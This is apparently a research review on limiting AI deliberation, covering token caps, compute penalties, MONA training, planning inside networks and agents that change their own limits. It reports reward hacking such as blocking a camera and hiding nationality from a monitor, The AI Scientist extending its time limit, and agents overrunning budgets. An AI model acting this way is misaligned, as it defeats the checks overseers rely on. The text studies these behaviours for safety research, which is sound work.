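Each row averages three training runs, and the reversal appeared in all 18. The trained models rarely used the extra tokens. In one run with the 8k cap, Qwen's accuracy was 50.4% at 8k tokens and 56.5% from 16k to 64k. Between 8k and 64k, the base model's accuracy rose from 9.2% to 78.8%. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this effect budget internalization.

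Part of the trained model's advantage at the cap comes from finishing its answers. The base Qwen model never completed an AIME answer within 4k tokens. Forcing it to stop there and answer raised its accuracy by 8.9 points, about a quarter of the gap between the two models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method raised the base model's accuracy from 4% to 60%. Stating a budget in the prompt had much less effect. When told that it had 4k tokens, the base model still wrote 23,400 on average.

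The trained model might have lost some ability, or it might simply stop early. To find out which, the researchers deleted its final answer, added the word "Wait" and had it continue, up to four times. With a 64k limit, this did not improve results on AIME, but it added 2.7 points on the science questions and 5.0 on coding tasks. They conclude that training had compressed the reasoning itself. But the test is rather weak, because the forced continuation added only about 2,600 tokens to an answer of about 5,000, while the base model uses 27,000. A model that could still benefit from a very long search might not improve in this test.

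An advantage of this limit is that nobody has to enforce it after training. The loss of usefulness depends on the task. On AIME, the 8k-trained model lost 28% of the base model's accuracy at 64k, so the limit would have to reduce harm by more than 28% to be worthwhile on such problems. On LiveCodeBench, a set of coding tasks, the 8k-trained model wrote 78% fewer tokens and scored only 1 point lower. The study measured accuracy and length but not misbehaviour, so it is unknown how much the limit reduces harm, if at all.

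### Why the cap becomes a habit

The model writes eight answers to each training question, and training makes the ones that score above average more likely and the others less likely. About 79% of the base Qwen model's answers to these questions run past 8k tokens, and all of those score 0, even if the reasoning was on its way to the right answer. Training therefore discourages long reasoning, whether it is good or bad.

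Zavidnyi and colleagues checked this explanation by changing one part of the training at a time, with an 8k cap during reinforcement learning. The differences are again measured against the base model on AIME.

| Training | At 8k | At 64k |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +41.3 | −22.3 |
| Easier questions, with fewer answers cut off | +11.6 | −6.8 |
| Cut-off answers left out of the training | +29.2 | −19.1 |
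| Extra penalty for answers close to the cap | +35.0 | −28.8 |
| Model made to answer when it reaches the cap | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| Stronger pull towards the base model | +23.2 | −8.6 |
| Imitating answers that ended naturally within 4k | −1.4 | +4.3 |
| Imitating longer answers cut off at 4k | +9.3 | −38.4 |

Leaving out the cut-off answers changed little, since only short answers could earn a reward either way. When the model had to answer at the cap, long attempts could also earn a reward, and the habit nearly disappeared. The gain at 8k disappeared too, presumably because the model no longer had to finish in time to earn a reward, and the tests counted unfinished answers as wrong.

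The last two rows are the most informative, because both sets of examples were about equally short and had right answers, but only the artificially shortened ones did damage. The habit forms when training rewards the model for stopping before it would otherwise have finished; short examples alone do not create it. A developer who wanted a lasting limit would therefore count unfinished answers as failures and choose problems on which the model usually overruns the cap. Many developers may have already done this without intending to limit anything. However, these are small models, and each variation had only one training run.

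### Training with a price on computation

A cap treats a useful token and a useless one alike. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, instead built a reward from the value of computation, Russell and Wefald's measure of whether more thinking is worthwhile. For a question x with a known right answer y, a chain of thought z earns

$$\log \pi(y \mid z, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\,\ell(z)$$

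where π is the probability that the model gives the right answer, ℓ(z) is the number of tokens in the chain and γ is the price per token. With a price of 0.01, reasoning that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 is worth up to 139 tokens, and reasoning that raises it from 0.9 to 0.99 is worth about 10. The logarithm has an odd effect on very hard questions. Going from 0.001 to 0.01 would justify 230 tokens, although the answer would still almost certainly be wrong.

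The model writes four reasoning chains for each question, and the researchers retrain it on those with an above-average reward. Because all four chains belong to the same question, the middle term of the reward is the same for each and doesn't affect which are chosen. The method therefore favours the shorter of two equally helpful chains, but it doesn't test whether reasoning works better than answering immediately unless one of the four happens to be very short.

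The training still made Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, write less. It used 146 tokens per question, compared with 215 for a version trained only on whether its answers were right. Its accuracy was 63.5%, compared with 61.9% for that version, a difference within the margin of error. A smaller Llama model learned to write about half as much on easy questions as on hard ones.

De Sabbata and colleagues report only token use and accuracy, and their training data came with reliable answers. If a flawed test replaced those answers, the same reward would favour whatever passed the test in the fewest tokens, which for a coding agent might well be cheating.

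### Deadlines and shared budgets

Tokens are a poor measure of time for an agent that has to wait for its tools. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a model a timer it could check and trained it first to imitate examples that had met their deadlines, then by reinforcement learning. Late answers received no reward, while correct answers on time received a bonus that grew with the share of the allowed time used, reaching 71% of its maximum at the halfway point and 100% at the deadline.

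This makes sense for getting the most out of a budget, but it is the opposite of penalising computation. A model that finds a good answer early gains by continuing, which a designer worried about excessive search would want to avoid. Training also did more to help the model finish on time than to help it answer correctly. With three-quarters of its usual time, the trained model finished 53.3% of AIME problems before the deadline, up from 30.0%, but its accuracy rose only from 26.7% to 33.3%.

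Models are also bad at deciding how to divide a token budget. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven reasoning models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. Each question had a stated number of points, and one token budget covered the whole exam. An agent that followed the theory of when to stop thinking would put its effort where it expected the most points per token. These models mostly worked through the questions in order and put less and less effort into the later ones, and the number of points had almost no effect.

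In the 20-question exams, the five smaller models did substantial work on only 40% of the questions, and one of the two larger models on only 23%. In a set of 10-question exams, about a third of all reasoning tokens went to questions that the same model had failed even when given 40,960 tokens per question. When the hardest questions came first and were worth the fewest points, the two larger models scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easy, valuable ones came first. When told to plan, the smaller models increased their coverage of the long exams from 40% to 54%, but the extra effort didn't go to the more valuable questions.

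For safety, the order in which a capped agent does its tasks matters more than the points it loses. If it works through them in sequence, the cap cuts off whatever comes last, which in practical work is often checking, such as running the tests or looking for side effects. Fan and colleagues found that on 20-question exams, models scored 5 points higher when each question had its own equal share of the tokens than when the model divided them itself. A designer could similarly reserve part of the budget that the agent can use only for checks.

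### Shorter reasoning and harmful requests

These four studies measured performance, not harm. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, came closer by testing whether models still refuse harmful requests after developers have shortened their reasoning. The results for Qwen3-8B varied with the method:

| Method | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmful agent tasks completed |
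|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 55.5% |
| L1 (reinforcement learning to match a requested length) | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| The instruction "Be concise" | 63.0% | 52.0% |
| TokenSkip (leaving out less important tokens) | 65.3% | 54.3% |
| Training that also takes safety into account | 65.0% | 55.4% |

L1 did clear damage, and the other methods did less. On another 8-billion-parameter model, the last method raised the share of safe responses from 71.5% to 82.2%. Reasoning length therefore can't fully explain the results.

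The training data may also contribute. Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, note that L1's original training covered only science and mathematics. They trained two L1 models further on safety examples with randomly chosen length targets, and both then gave safe answers to more jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get round a model's refusals). The models were safer at longer lengths, although the test had only 60 prompts.

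Both studies are about people asking a model for something harmful. Neither measures specification gaming, and a model could refuse every dangerous request and still cheat on its tests.

### Training with a short horizon

Farquhar and colleagues measured gaming when they studied MONA, a short-horizon training method. In MONA, an overseer judges how useful each step will be later without seeing what it leads to. The method is aimed at hacks that need at least two steps.

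In the task where a model writes tests and then a program, the model is rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for covering difficult cases. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 1, and the program then earns 1 against easy tests and 0.7 against thorough ones. Ordinary training adds up the reward from both steps, so it favours easy tests, which total 2, over thorough ones, which total 1.7. With a one-step horizon, both kinds of test earn 1, so training favours neither. In the experiment, the MONA model got a lower measured reward than the ordinary one but did better on hidden, high-quality tests. However, when the overseer approves equally of the options, the model keeps whatever habits it started with, which may be bad.

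In a second task, a model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based on the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and expressing doubts about an English applicant with identical finances. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never detected this. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary model's score dropped sharply, but the MONA model's did not. The MONA model also scored close to the best possible without using nationality.

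The third task is a small grid where an agent earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera and push in a second box. After ordinary training, a neural-network agent did this 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed these results from the released data, without repeating the full training. Longer horizons made the hack more likely, but when the overseer's estimates were noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Designers may therefore have to find a horizon long enough for the task but too short for the hack.

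In these tasks the limit removed the gaming and made the agents more useful, though a limit could be justified without that second benefit. But the researchers designed the tasks so that a hack was available and well rewarded, and a fourth task, a simulated auction, gave inconclusive results. Where there is nothing to hack, the limit only makes the agent less useful, because the agent can't learn good long-term plans that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues cite "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a blunder, and an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first.

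Providing approval also takes a lot of resources. A less demanding substitute is to have a frozen copy of the model finish the task and use the result as the approval. In the loan task, this led the hack to return because the model learned to write summaries that influenced the frozen copy's decision. Heath trained classifiers to provide the approval instead. His best run had no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it had probably learned too little to perform either the task or the hack.

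### Whether a trained-in limit survives more training

Developers often train a model in several stages, and a limit learned in one stage has to last through the next. Of these studies, only *Timely Machine* includes anything like a test of this. Ma and colleagues trained the model that had learned by imitation to meet deadlines further, using ordinary reinforcement learning with no time limit. The table shows the percentage of answers it finished within three-quarters of its usual time.

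| Stage | AIME | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.0 | 36.0 | 48.0 |
| After imitating punctual examples | 46.7 | 48.0 | 56.0 |
| After further training without a time limit | 33.3 | 46.0 | 48.0 |

The further training undid all of the improvement on MATH, four-fifths of it on AIME and a sixth of it on GPQA. The numbers are small. The AIME percentages fit a set of 30 questions, which would mean a drop from 14 questions to 10. Still, the result is not a good sign for limits that depend on habit.

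Budget internalization could prove more durable or just as fragile. If developers continued training with a 64k-token cap, long correct answers could earn rewards again, which should weaken the habit of stopping early. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model writes, and a model that nearly always stops at 5,000 tokens writes few long ones. Zavidnyi and colleagues have released their trained models, so other researchers could test this fairly easily.

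Farquhar and colleagues also used MONA to train a grid agent that already blocked the camera, and training with a short horizon stopped it from doing so. This is useful for repairing an agent that has learned to hack. The result also suggests that later training on long-term rewards could teach the hack again, since it would restore the incentive that MONA removes. A developer who relies on such a limit should apply it in the last stage of training, or repeat the safety tests after every later stage.

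## Evidence of planning inside trained networks

Most limits on deliberation count something visible from outside the network, such as tokens, tool calls or moves. The network runs through its layers at least once between counted units, and it may do some of its planning during those passes. How much planning a limit misses depends on how much the network can do in them.

Hubinger and colleagues raised this worry about learned optimisation. They call the training process the base optimiser, and a trained network that runs its own search a mesa-optimiser. In 2019 nobody had a clear example of a mesa-optimiser. Researchers have since looked inside trained networks, and the most detailed evidence comes from a small network that plays a puzzle game.

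### A network that learned to plan

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used reinforcement learning to train a network on this game, following a design from 2019. They gave it no search procedure and no model of how the game works. It lost 0.1 reward for every move, gained 1 for each box it put on a target and gained 10 for finishing the level. Before each move, the network applies three layers three times, so every move gets nine layers of computation, however hard the position is. Because the network is recurrent, it also carries its internal activations over from one move to the next.

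To look for a plan, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activations. The most useful probe predicted, for each square, which way the network would next push a box from there. It correctly predicted over 90% of box moves 50 moves in advance.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Taufeeque and colleagues edited the activations to change the predicted direction of a box. The box went the new way 49% of the time. In some of the failures, the new direction would have left the box stuck. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without trapping the box, the rate was 82.5%, though three tries also make success more likely.

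In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) changed whole routes in a similar network. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player to reach the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing the last box. Without edits, the network took the short route. They then edited the activations to represent the short route as squares the network would never use and the long route as its next step. Editing the third layer this way made the network take the long route in 98.8% of the first set and 80.6% of the second. Random edits of about the same size did so in 27.8% and 4.1%.

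The plan also improves with more computation. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network six extra thinking steps at the start of a level, during which it kept seeing the same position and its chosen moves had no effect. This raised its success rate by 4.7%. On the levels it solved only with the extra steps, the network without them pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early. So for this network, less deliberation means more irreversible mistakes, which a safety limit is supposed to reduce.

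### Walking in circles

The network also gets extra thinking time even when nobody provides it. Early in some levels, it walks in a circle without touching any boxes. This doesn't advance the puzzle, and each move carries a penalty of 0.1. But the network computes on every move, so a circle of four moves gives it another 36 layers of computation before it has to push a box.

It makes sense that training would favour this. Four moves lose 0.4 and finishing the level gains 10, so the detour is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than about four percentage points. The penalty on moves also penalises computation, and the network behaves roughly as predicted by the theory of when to stop thinking, although nobody designed it to.

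Taufeeque and colleagues compared the plan during these cycles with the plan at the same stage of other games. They measured accuracy with F1, which accounts for both missed and false predictions.

| | During cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the plan at the outset | 51% | 68% |
| Gain in accuracy per move | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per move | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

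The network tends to circle when its plan is poor, and the plan then improves 60% faster than at other times. Difficult positions could explain both, so the researchers also intervened. Giving the network six free thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When they replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the network made the same moves as before for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. They also retrained it with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty. The smaller the penalty, the more often the network stood still instead of walking, but the total time it spent circling or standing still hardly changed. A few cycles are probably accidents, but these results together would be difficult to explain if the circling had nothing to do with planning.

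Although this network used only nine layers per move, it could deliberate for longer by making more moves, much as language-model agents replaced reasoning with more calls. A designer who looked only at the per-move figure would have wrongly thought that its deliberation was fixed. A limit on moves closes this gap. The tests stopped each level after 120 moves, so the network could use at most 1,080 layers of computation per level, including any it gained by circling.

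### Whether the network searches

A network can have a plan without having compared it with others. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search, which they defined as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They found no sign that it held several plans at once, and they failed to train a probe to read a plan's value. The thinking time a level required also didn't track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined.

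Bush and colleagues saw behaviour much more like search. In their snapshots, the plan grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, in several places at once, and the network dropped routes that turned out to be blocked. They compare this to parallel bidirectional search, which works from both ends of a problem until the two halves meet. This part of their evidence consists of examples, so it is not conclusive.

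A later paper by four of the 2024 researchers, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), removes most of that doubt. They worked out much of the algorithm from the network's weights. The network stores 96 grids of numbers that line up with the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in a certain direction. Erasing what these 59 grids carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

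The planning then goes roughly like this:

- The network marks a few squares next to each box and each target as the beginnings of routes.
- One set of weights extends every route a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
- Obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights pass these back along the route and erase it, which lets another route take over.
- Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

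When the researchers cut the connections behind the last step, both routes stayed active. The network therefore holds competing plans at once and selects between them, which meets most of the 2024 definition of search. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately. They call the network a mesa-optimiser, which I think is fair, although it searches only box routes in one game.

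The network's learned values also differ from the reward that trained it. The reward subtracts 0.1 for each move, but the network's activations are just as strong for a long route as for a short one. It usually takes the short route only because it extends routes at a limited speed and the short one connects first. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but it suggests a problem for anyone hoping to train an agent to penalise its own computation. An agent that can rewrite itself has a reason to keep such a penalty only if the penalty is part of what it values. Here, training with a penalty on every move changed how the search runs, but the penalty did not become one of the values that the search compares. This result comes from one small network, so it can't establish how common the pattern is.

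Findings from Sokoban may not generalise. The network has only 1.29 million parameters, and its grid-shaped layers suit a game on a grid. Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Fewer layers per move

If the circling network can spread its planning over many moves, cutting the number of layers per move might not restrict it much either. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested this in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) by training Sokoban networks that did about the same amount of computation per move. Each network had either many narrow layers or a few wide ones, and either carried its activations from move to move or started afresh each time.

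The networks that started afresh needed depth, and with the most computation they were still improving at 16 layers. The recurrent networks scored higher and did best with two to four layers. In a direct comparison, a four-layer recurrent network had a more complete plan at first, but a two-layer one caught up within a few moves and performed almost identically.

So a cap on depth delays a recurrent network's plan by a few moves and otherwise has little effect. However, increasing the total amount of computation improved both kinds of network at every depth Anokhin and colleagues tried, so reducing it would presumably hurt both.

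### How deep a language model can plan in one pass

Most language models are transformers, which produce each token with a forward pass, a single run from the bottom layer to the top. During later passes, each layer can read only activations that lower layers produced in earlier passes, so information can return to the lower layers only as a token the model has written. This limits how many planning steps a model can take in sequence without writing any text.

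Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured that limit with a simple puzzle. Several branches of equal length lead away from a central point. Given a jumbled list of the connections and the name of one endpoint, the model has to name the first point on the branch that leads there. The branches look alike near the centre, so the model must trace the whole path, and it has to answer immediately, so it must do this within one pass. They use a generous standard, counting a model as able to plan at a given depth if it clearly beats guessing for at least one number of branches.

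| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Further training on the puzzle | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Further training on the puzzle | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning turned off | None | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning turned off | Worked examples in the prompt | 7 |

This is little progress for such a large increase in size. By contrast, models trained to write out the path as they traced it back solved puzzles 20 steps deep after only 20 training updates.

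The table does not establish a limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass. Each model was trained on puzzles of a single depth and received feedback only on its final answer, so it got no credit for tracing half the path correctly. Models trained on depths of six, seven or eight never did better than guessing, but models trained on shallower puzzles could solve some that were eight deep. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis also cite earlier research in which small transformers learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead in one pass because their training mixed easy puzzles with hard ones.

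The main difficulty is therefore discovering the method. A model's ordinary training data contains easy and hard versions of many problems, so it may plan more deeply on familiar tasks than on this puzzle. Models newer than GPT-5.4, which dates from March 2026, may also get further.

### How far ahead language models plan

A model can also plan for something it will write several words later. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for this kind of planning. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word, and the same representation must shape the words leading up to it.

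Their simplest test is a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because the word after it is "accountant". Of the five sizes of Qwen-3 model they tested, the two smallest, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a". The largest, with 14 billion, wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. They also found internal features that represented the coming word. Switching these features off made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying their strength by five made the models much better at it, including mid-sized ones that usually got it wrong.

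To test for planning beyond a single word, Hanna and Ameisen gave the models the first line of a rhyming couplet and let them write the second. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models finish on a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words in between suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models seem to represent the sound they should end on, but mostly don't choose words to fit it until they are close to the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with earlier research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, which picked a rhyme such as "rabbit" in advance and built the line around it.

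Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, ran a similar test on Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break before the second line. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, though with only five pairs of couplets the true figure could be anywhere from 48% to 78%. In every other model, the replacement had almost no effect, because those models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line when they needed it. *What's the plan?* (2026) steered models from four families in a comparable way, and by Ma and Rui's account it also found that most of them relied on that last word.

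Being able to read a future word in a model's activations is poor evidence that the model is planning, yet many older claims about planning in language models rely on this evidence alone.

Researchers can also test foresight using a model's written reasoning. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations at each point in its chain of thought, across 12 kinds of task. In one task, the model has to say whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. When Qwen3-32B had one digit left to count, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51, no better than a coin toss. Just after the last digit, the probability was 0.94, so the model was working out the answer as it wrote.

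On common-sense and general-knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens. Using these early signals, the researchers let Qwen3-32B skip its written reasoning on 16.2% of the common-sense questions and 12.4% of a set of general-knowledge questions. Its average accuracy over all the tasks fell by only 0.03 points, so a cap on reasoning for questions like these removes text the model didn't need.

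A failed probe is also weak evidence. In Sokoban, the researchers' probe for a plan's value found nothing, but a year later they found value-like activations by reading the weights. Hanna and Ameisen also point out that ordinary language-model training puts little pressure on a model to plan, because the model always continues from correct text, even if it would have written something else. A model trained by reinforcement learning, like the Sokoban network, has to continue from the results of its own earlier choices. Agents trained this way may well plan further ahead than the models in these studies.

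### What a budget would have to count

On the evidence so far, a cap on tokens still restricts long plans in an ordinary transformer. But a cap that counts only reasoning tokens allows much more planning than it appears to. A coding agent limited to 500 tokens of reasoning that then writes a 2,000-token program gets 2,500 forward passes, and each one can include a few steps of planning. Counting every token would fix this. However, if larger models plan more deeply in each pass, the same cap will permit more deliberation with each new generation, and designers will have to keep lowering it.

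Token caps fail much more badly for language models that can loop. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish et al., 2025) describes a model that can run one block of layers as many times as its operators like before it writes anything. If the block had four layers, 50 repetitions would put 200 layers of computation behind a single token. A budget of 1,000 tokens would then be almost no guide to how long the model had been thinking.

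This no longer concerns only research models. *What is neuralese?*, a forum post about reasoning that a model does in its activations instead of in words, discusses the design of OpenAI's Astra. One defence of that design is that the total number of consecutive steps is low, but according to the post, people outside the company have no direct evidence for this.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a way to measure opaque serial depth, a concept from a 2026 Google DeepMind paper. It is roughly the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without writing anything a person could read. A designer could cap this depth, for instance by limiting the number of loops per token. Longer plans would then have to be written out, where a monitor could read them and they would count towards a token budget. The cap wouldn't limit total computation, though, since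 the model could still write more.

A cap on total computation covers every case here. It counts the Sokoban network's circling, a transformer's planning between tokens and a looping model's repetitions, because all of them use processor time or arithmetic operations. A penalty on computation has to be set in the same units, or the agent can avoid it by moving its planning to wherever computation isn't penalised. The company that runs a model can measure these quantities on its own hardware. Everyone else has to rely on what the company reports, which is why Redwood Research wants AI companies to publish how much hidden reasoning their designs allow.

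## AI agents that can change their own limits

In theory, an agent has a reason to loosen any limit that its goal doesn't include. Real agents' behaviour has depended largely on whether the limit was in code they could edit. Most of the evidence is from single incidents, with few measured rates.

### The AI Scientist's time limit

The best-known incident, in 2024, involved The AI Scientist, a system built by the company Sakana AI and researchers at two universities. It uses language models to design a machine-learning experiment, write the code, run it and write a paper about the results. Each run of the code had a two-hour limit. When an experiment took too long, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster.

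Sakana AI listed this among the system's "bloopers" and named sandboxing as the remedy, which means running code in an environment closed off from everything else. The developers' paper, *The AI Scientist* (2024), reports that the system had minimal sandboxing. It recommends strict isolation, restricted internet access and a limit on storage. One run had used nearly a terabyte. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a later account in which the developers say that such attempts are easy to spot and patch, but that a more devious agent might be harder to oversee. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) still describes the system's sandboxing as minimal.

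Nobody has published how often these attempts happen. The system produced hundreds of papers in about a week, and "some cases" could mean one run in ten or one in a thousand.

The incident is also poor evidence that the system wanted more time. Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* quotes Jimmy Koppel, who looked into the case and pointed out that the coding tool works by showing a language model an error and asking for a fix. If the error is that time ran out, removing the limit is an obvious fix. The prompts that Sakana AI released don't appear to mention the time limit, so the model may have had no way to tell that it was a rule rather than an ordinary setting. That makes the behaviour less sinister, but the limit would have failed either way. The incident shows that a 2024 model could change a limit in code it was already editing, but nobody tested whether it would have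 done so against a clear instruction.

In the research system described in *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), the coding agent sets its own time limit, up to a fixed ceiling, so it can allow more time for a slow analysis. *CodeScientist* (2025) lists two enforced limits, 90 minutes for each round of debugging and six hours for all rounds of an experiment. The six-hour limit prevents an agent from starting new rounds indefinitely and allows at most four full-length ones.

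### Reasoning effort as a brake on self-improvement

An agent that improves the way AI systems learn could help to produce a more capable successor. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current agents do this and how much it depends on their reasoning effort. Agents worked on ten research projects, each with its own training algorithm, and had four hours on one graphics processor to improve the algorithm. After the agent had to stop, its code trained a model from scratch for up to 12 hours, and an evaluator the agent could never access scored the result. A score of 0.1 means the new algorithm is as good as the original, and 1 is the best possible result.

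The agents could change how a run goes, for instance by training for longer, or change the learning algorithm. The share of submissions that changed the algorithm rose from 8.0% at the lowest effort to 64.0% at the highest. The table shows these shares alongside the average scores of three GPT-5.6 models, the only models with a "none" setting, and of Claude Opus 5, the strongest model in the study.

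| Effort | Changed the learning algorithm (five models) | Score, GPT-5.6 models | Score, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 0.094 | not available |
| Low | 39% | 0.129 | 0.272 |
| Medium | 33% | 0.134 | 0.288 |
| High | 49% | 0.161 | 0.278 |
| Extra high | 65% | 0.162 | 0.190 |
| Maximum | 64% | 0.204 | 0.225 |

Limiting reasoning effort seems to strongly restrain the GPT-5.6 models. With no reasoning, their average submission made the algorithm slightly worse. Between the lowest and highest effort settings, the median number of times an agent tested its ideas rose from 4 to 16, and the median number of lines it edited rose from 18 to 246. The rise from 8% to 64% probably overstates the effect, because the higher figure includes Claude models and the lower one doesn't. But the GPT-5.6 scores, which come from the same models throughout, also more than doubled.

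Part of the slowdown comes from attempts that failed outright. Nineteen of the 290 attempts produced no usable model, and 12 of those were at the two lowest settings. In this benchmark, the useful work and the self-improvement are also the same thing, so the scores can't establish whether a limit would reduce danger more than usefulness.

Limiting effort barely restrains Claude Opus 5, which scored higher at low effort than every other model did at any effort. Its scores fell at the two highest settings, but this drop depends on one task, training a small language model to play Sokoban. Without that task, its average rises from 0.191 at low effort to 0.231 at maximum effort, and low effort still puts it ahead of all the other models. An effort cap that restrains today's weaker models may therefore do little to restrain a stronger one.

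A time limit has a similar weakness. One agent had to combine 72 image-recognition models into a single better one, and testing each combination took about 190 seconds, so four hours would allow about 76 tests. The agent first built a faster testing tool that took 0.38 seconds per test, which would allow about 38,000. This broke no rule, and a human engineer would have been praised for it. But if a designer had chosen four hours to limit the search, the agent could have run about 500 times as many tests as the designer intended.

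Low-effort attempts are also cheap enough to repeat. The median attempt by a GPT-5.6 model cost $1.69 at the lowest setting, which uses no reasoning, and $34.60 at the highest, so one maximum-effort attempt costs about as much as 20 without reasoning. If each of those 20 had an independent 8% chance of changing the learning algorithm, the chance of at least one change would be about 81%. Most of the changes might be poor, but an agent able to start copies of itself could test the changes and keep the best. The cap would have to cover all the copies together to restrain the agent.

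Current systems scored 0.166 on average across 290 attempts, and 124 of those attempts made the algorithm worse. The best system averaged 0.250, about a sixth of the way from the original algorithms to the best possible result. The researchers set the effort level and the deadline from outside, so these scores measure capability and don't show whether an agent would try to escape either limit.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolding

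A language-model agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the surrounding code that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and search procedure. Several projects let agents rewrite the scaffold without changing the model. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes current systems of this kind as bounded loops that people can verify, with objectives and safety rules set by people.

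*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes coding agents that edit their own code inside a sandbox, with a strict time limit on each execution. After 80 rounds, the agents could repair 50% of the software faults in a standard benchmark, up from 20%. One of their edits had them make several attempts at a task and use another model to pick the best. This is best-of-*n* sampling with a model's judgement as the proxy, so the agents had made themselves more selective while the time limit stayed in place. The developers found no evidence of harmful behaviour, which is reassuring but doesn't measure how often such behaviour occurs.

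In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a system that proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent over eight days. They deliberately gave each working version the same amount of money for each task, covering both its tokens and the running of its code. A fixed rule kept a rewrite only if it scored better on hidden data, and seven passed. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 of an agent that the company's engineers had built for commercial use.

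Like the Go program that allocated its simulations more cleverly, the agent got more out of an unchanged budget. Its rate of reward hacking on a separate set of programming tasks fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the engineers' version. The hidden scores may explain this, since a rewrite that only helped the agent game the scores it could see would have gained nothing. Unlike the evidence from the AI Scientist's attempts, these figures are measured rates, but they show how often the agent gamed a test, not how often it broke a budget.

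### Budgets outside the agent's reach

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) gives the most detailed record of a budget under strain. It describes a system that searches for solutions to open research problems by launching other agents, each of which works for up to an hour in its own sandbox. The system may rewrite its prompts, tools and notes, but it can't write to the "kernel", the part that keeps the scores, the budget and the rules for accepting changes. The kernel also keeps its own record of what the agents do instead of relying on their reports.

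A session with a $10 budget cost $13.88, although no agent had tampered with anything, because the budget only stopped new agents from starting. One agent that was already running spent $7.15 by itself. Ganesan then added a cap for each agent, normally $4, which the kernel checks before every call to the model. Five later runs reached the cap.

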